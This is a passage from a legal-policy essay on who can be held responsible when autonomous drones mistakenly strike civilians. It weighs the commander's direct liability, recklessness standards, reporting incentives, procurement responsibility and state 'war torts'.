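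### Charging the commander for her own decision

A commander can be charged with direct responsibility even if no subordinate committed a crime. The major decided to launch the drones on Friday, and the prosecutor could charge her with intentionally directing an attack against civilians.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". According to Spadaro, ICC judges interpret the second part as requiring virtual certainty. The major meant to destroy rocket launchers. Her reports suggested that about one target in 20 was wrong, so she could expect any given attack to be lawful.

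A court would probably look at what the commander expected from the particular attack, or at most from Friday's mission. A prosecutor might try to add the attacks together and argue that a commander who plans a long campaign is virtually certain to hit civilians. If one target in 20 is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of attacking at least one civilian vehicle is about 95% over 60 more targets and 99% over 90. But the same reasoning could make a criminal of any commander who uses artillery for long enough, since some shells will eventually go astray.

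The separate crime of launching an attack that will cause clearly excessive civilian harm is no easier to prove. A prosecutor would have to show that the major knew the attack would cause such harm, but she expected to hit a launcher.

Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack is a war crime if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. The ICRC interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The ICTY took the same view in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Bo and colleagues cite the tribunal's later judgments on General Strugar, whose forces shelled Dubrovnik, and the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić. None of these cases concerned a weapon that had chosen the wrong target by itself, but recklessness fits the major's conduct much better than virtual certainty does.

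The ICTY has closed, so its standard now matters mainly in national courts and in arguments about how to read the Rome Statute. Lawyers disagree about whether the word "intentionally" in the Statute's list of war crimes covers a person who foresees a likely result and accepts it. Buchan and Tsagourias think the ICC has excluded this state of mind, which is partly why they turn to command responsibility.

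Even if recklessness is enough, the major has a defence. The software had chosen correctly 38 times out of 40. At the tested error rate of one in 100, two or more errors in 40 targets would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so she might sincerely have believed they were bad luck. The launchers may also have been firing at a town, in which case grounding every drone would have left its residents in greater danger. But she could have made the operator approve each attack, or given him one drone to watch instead of four. If she knew about the risk and could easily have reduced it, changing nothing is hard to justify.

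A prosecutor would do better to charge the commander with Friday's launch than with having no suspension procedure. The launch was an act on a known date, and the two reports show what she knew by then. If she had grounded the drones on Thursday, the villagers would have survived. It is much less certain that a procedure would have saved them, because a sensible rule might have stopped the drones only after four errors in 50, and this unit had recorded two. A procedure would have saved them only if it had a stricter trigger, such as a single strike on a civilian vehicle.

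Bo and colleagues note that failing to take precautions is not itself an international crime, but can help to prove that a commander intended to attack civilians. The major's lack of a procedure would be weak evidence of intent, because a careless commander might also have had none. The evidence would be stronger if the major had written a rule to stop after one such strike and then ignored it.

Without the earlier reports, the direct charge would probably fail. Bo and colleagues explain that a person cannot be criminally responsible for behaviour that nobody could foresee, and that users of a weapon may generally assume that its developers and testers did their work properly. Even without the reports, if the manual approved the drones only for roads without civilian traffic and the major sent them over a busy one, that could help to prove she knew of the risk.

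The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, whose work Bo (2025) criticises, does not think this gap in responsibility is unique to machines. Soldiers' honest mistakes also go unpunished, so he thinks the gap should worry people only if autonomous weapons widen it. Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable and that calling something a "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process. Heller's comparison is fair for a first, unforeseeable error, but it is less convincing after two reports, when the question is why a human kept using the weapon.

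A commander may face other charges under national law. Some countries punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, according to Bo and colleagues, and American laws on negligent killing could cover some conduct in war. An American officer could also be charged with dereliction of duty. Enemy courts would have less freedom to apply their ordinary criminal law, because lawful combatants are immune from prosecution for violence that complies with the law of war.

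### The incentive not to ask for reports

The operator's reports are the best evidence against the major. If she had discouraged him from writing them, a prosecutor might have been unable to prove that she knew about the risk. A commander who thinks only of her own legal position therefore has a reason not to set up a reporting system.

The ICTY's "had reason to know" standard does little to remove a commander's incentive not to ask. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard does more, because a commander who has to seek out information gains nothing by failing to ask. Buchan and Tsagourias add that she must scrutinise the information a weapon gives her instead of assuming it is reliable.

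But the "should have known" standard applies only to command responsibility, which still requires a crime by a subordinate. A direct charge best fits the major's conduct, but it depends on what she herself foresaw, even if the court accepts recklessness instead of intent. She therefore still has an incentive to stay ignorant. Charges based on negligence, such as dereliction, reduce that incentive because they can cover risks she ought to have noticed.

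Reports can also protect a commander who acts on them. If the major had required approval for every attack after Wednesday, the same reports would help show that she had responded to a known problem. Buchan and Tsagourias would not hold her liable for a wrong conclusion if her assessment was reasonable in the circumstances. Her legal risk is greatest if she collects reports but has no procedure for acting on them. A suspension procedure can therefore protect her as well as civilians, if she follows it.

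Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a court cannot infer a commander's knowledge from data that is incomplete, unintelligible or too large to manage. A commander could exploit this by having every drone send her hundreds of pages of logs. She would find it much harder to claim ignorance after receiving a one-line message that two of the last 40 targets were civilian.

### When the weapon acts too fast to give a warning

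The major had time to think between Wednesday's error and Friday's launch. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that a system acting at machine speed may cause harm before its commander has any warning. They write about cyber weapons, but a swarm of drones could raise the same problem.

Malik and colleagues also doubt that knowing what a weapon could do is enough to make a commander criminally liable. In the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, ICTY appeals judges rejected a negligence standard and held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". Malik and colleagues accept that the Rome Statute is broader. Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, are more pessimistic and consider the "should have known" standard impossible for a commander to meet when AI-enabled systems carry out tasks in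 a mission.

This is a good argument about a single fast attack. If a swarm strikes 30 targets in two minutes, nobody can learn from the first mistake in time to prevent the last. But the argument does not excuse launching the same swarm again the next morning, because someone could have reviewed the video by then. So "impossible" is too strong a word for a commander in the major's position.

Whether the first launch was reasonable is a separate question. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that she cannot control, cannot reliably predict, or has not tested. If a cyber weapon is already inside a closed enemy network and nobody can recall it, they suggest that she may even have to warn the enemy. Few commanders would do this willingly, so they have good reason to establish before launch whether they can control the weapon.

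Malik and colleagues propose a political check instead of a new crime. A government would have to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for certain offensive operations. They examined six such bodies, including those of the United States, Britain and India, and found that at most one could lawfully receive this notice today. The body could later ask why nobody had stopped a faulty weapon, but it would usually learn of the deployment too late to prevent the first error.

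### Holding officials or the state responsible

The people who approved a fast or unpredictable weapon might be better defendants than its commander if the commander has little influence over what it does. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, compares such a weapon to a soldier who arrives at the front straight from basic training. The commander has to trust whoever prepared the soldier, but can begin to influence him through leadership and discipline. The commander would have almost no influence on how a truly autonomous weapon makes decisions.

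Corn therefore thinks that most of the effort to ensure lawful behaviour should go into development and procurement. He would require more confidence in the weapon than in a soldier, partly because experts can examine software more thoroughly than a person's judgement. He would hold the official who approved a weapon criminally responsible if the approval process was objectively inadequate and the weapon then caused a violation of the law of war. He calls this "procurement responsibility" and hopes it would make officials more cautious. Jenks and Roff propose a similar "acquisition accountability", under which acquisition officials would be liable instead of the commander if the violations were objectively foreseeable.

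Corn admits that this does not fit existing doctrine, because procurement officials rarely command the people who use the weapon. Spadaro identifies further obstacles to prosecuting developers that would also apply to procurement officials. A war crime has to be connected to an armed conflict, and the official may have approved the drone years before the war began. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the official's conduct caused the crime, even though many other people had also made decisions about the weapon.

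Holding procurement officials responsible makes the most sense if the minibus was the first error. An official who ignored test results showing that the software confused buses with launchers would be far more to blame than a major who had seen only the manual. It makes less sense in the original incident, because by Wednesday the major knew about two errors that the official may never have heard of. She could also still ground the drones, so she had more control than the commander Corn imagines. The law could hold both of them responsible, and exempting the major would remove one of her reasons to ground the drones.

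The American law professor Rebecca Crootof would hold the state responsible for the harm instead. Spadaro quotes her view that it would be unjust to convict commanders for the actions of a weapon that they can neither predict nor punish. She proposes "war torts", which Malik and colleagues describe as a form of state rather than individual responsibility. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation. The villagers' families could then make a claim without proving what the major or the operator had been thinking.

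Existing law may not give them this. A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty, but Bo and colleagues note that it can be hard to establish whether an unintended incident breached the law of war at all. The major's government could reply that what happened to the minibus was a tragic accident and that it owed the families nothing. War torts would be most useful in that situation, especially if nobody had received a warning.

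Compensation would influence the major less, because the government would pay it. But a government that had to pay for every wrongly targeted minibus would have a financial reason to require suspension procedures and discipline officers who ignored them. The strength of that reason would depend on the size of the payments, because a rich state at war might prefer to pay and keep the drones flying.
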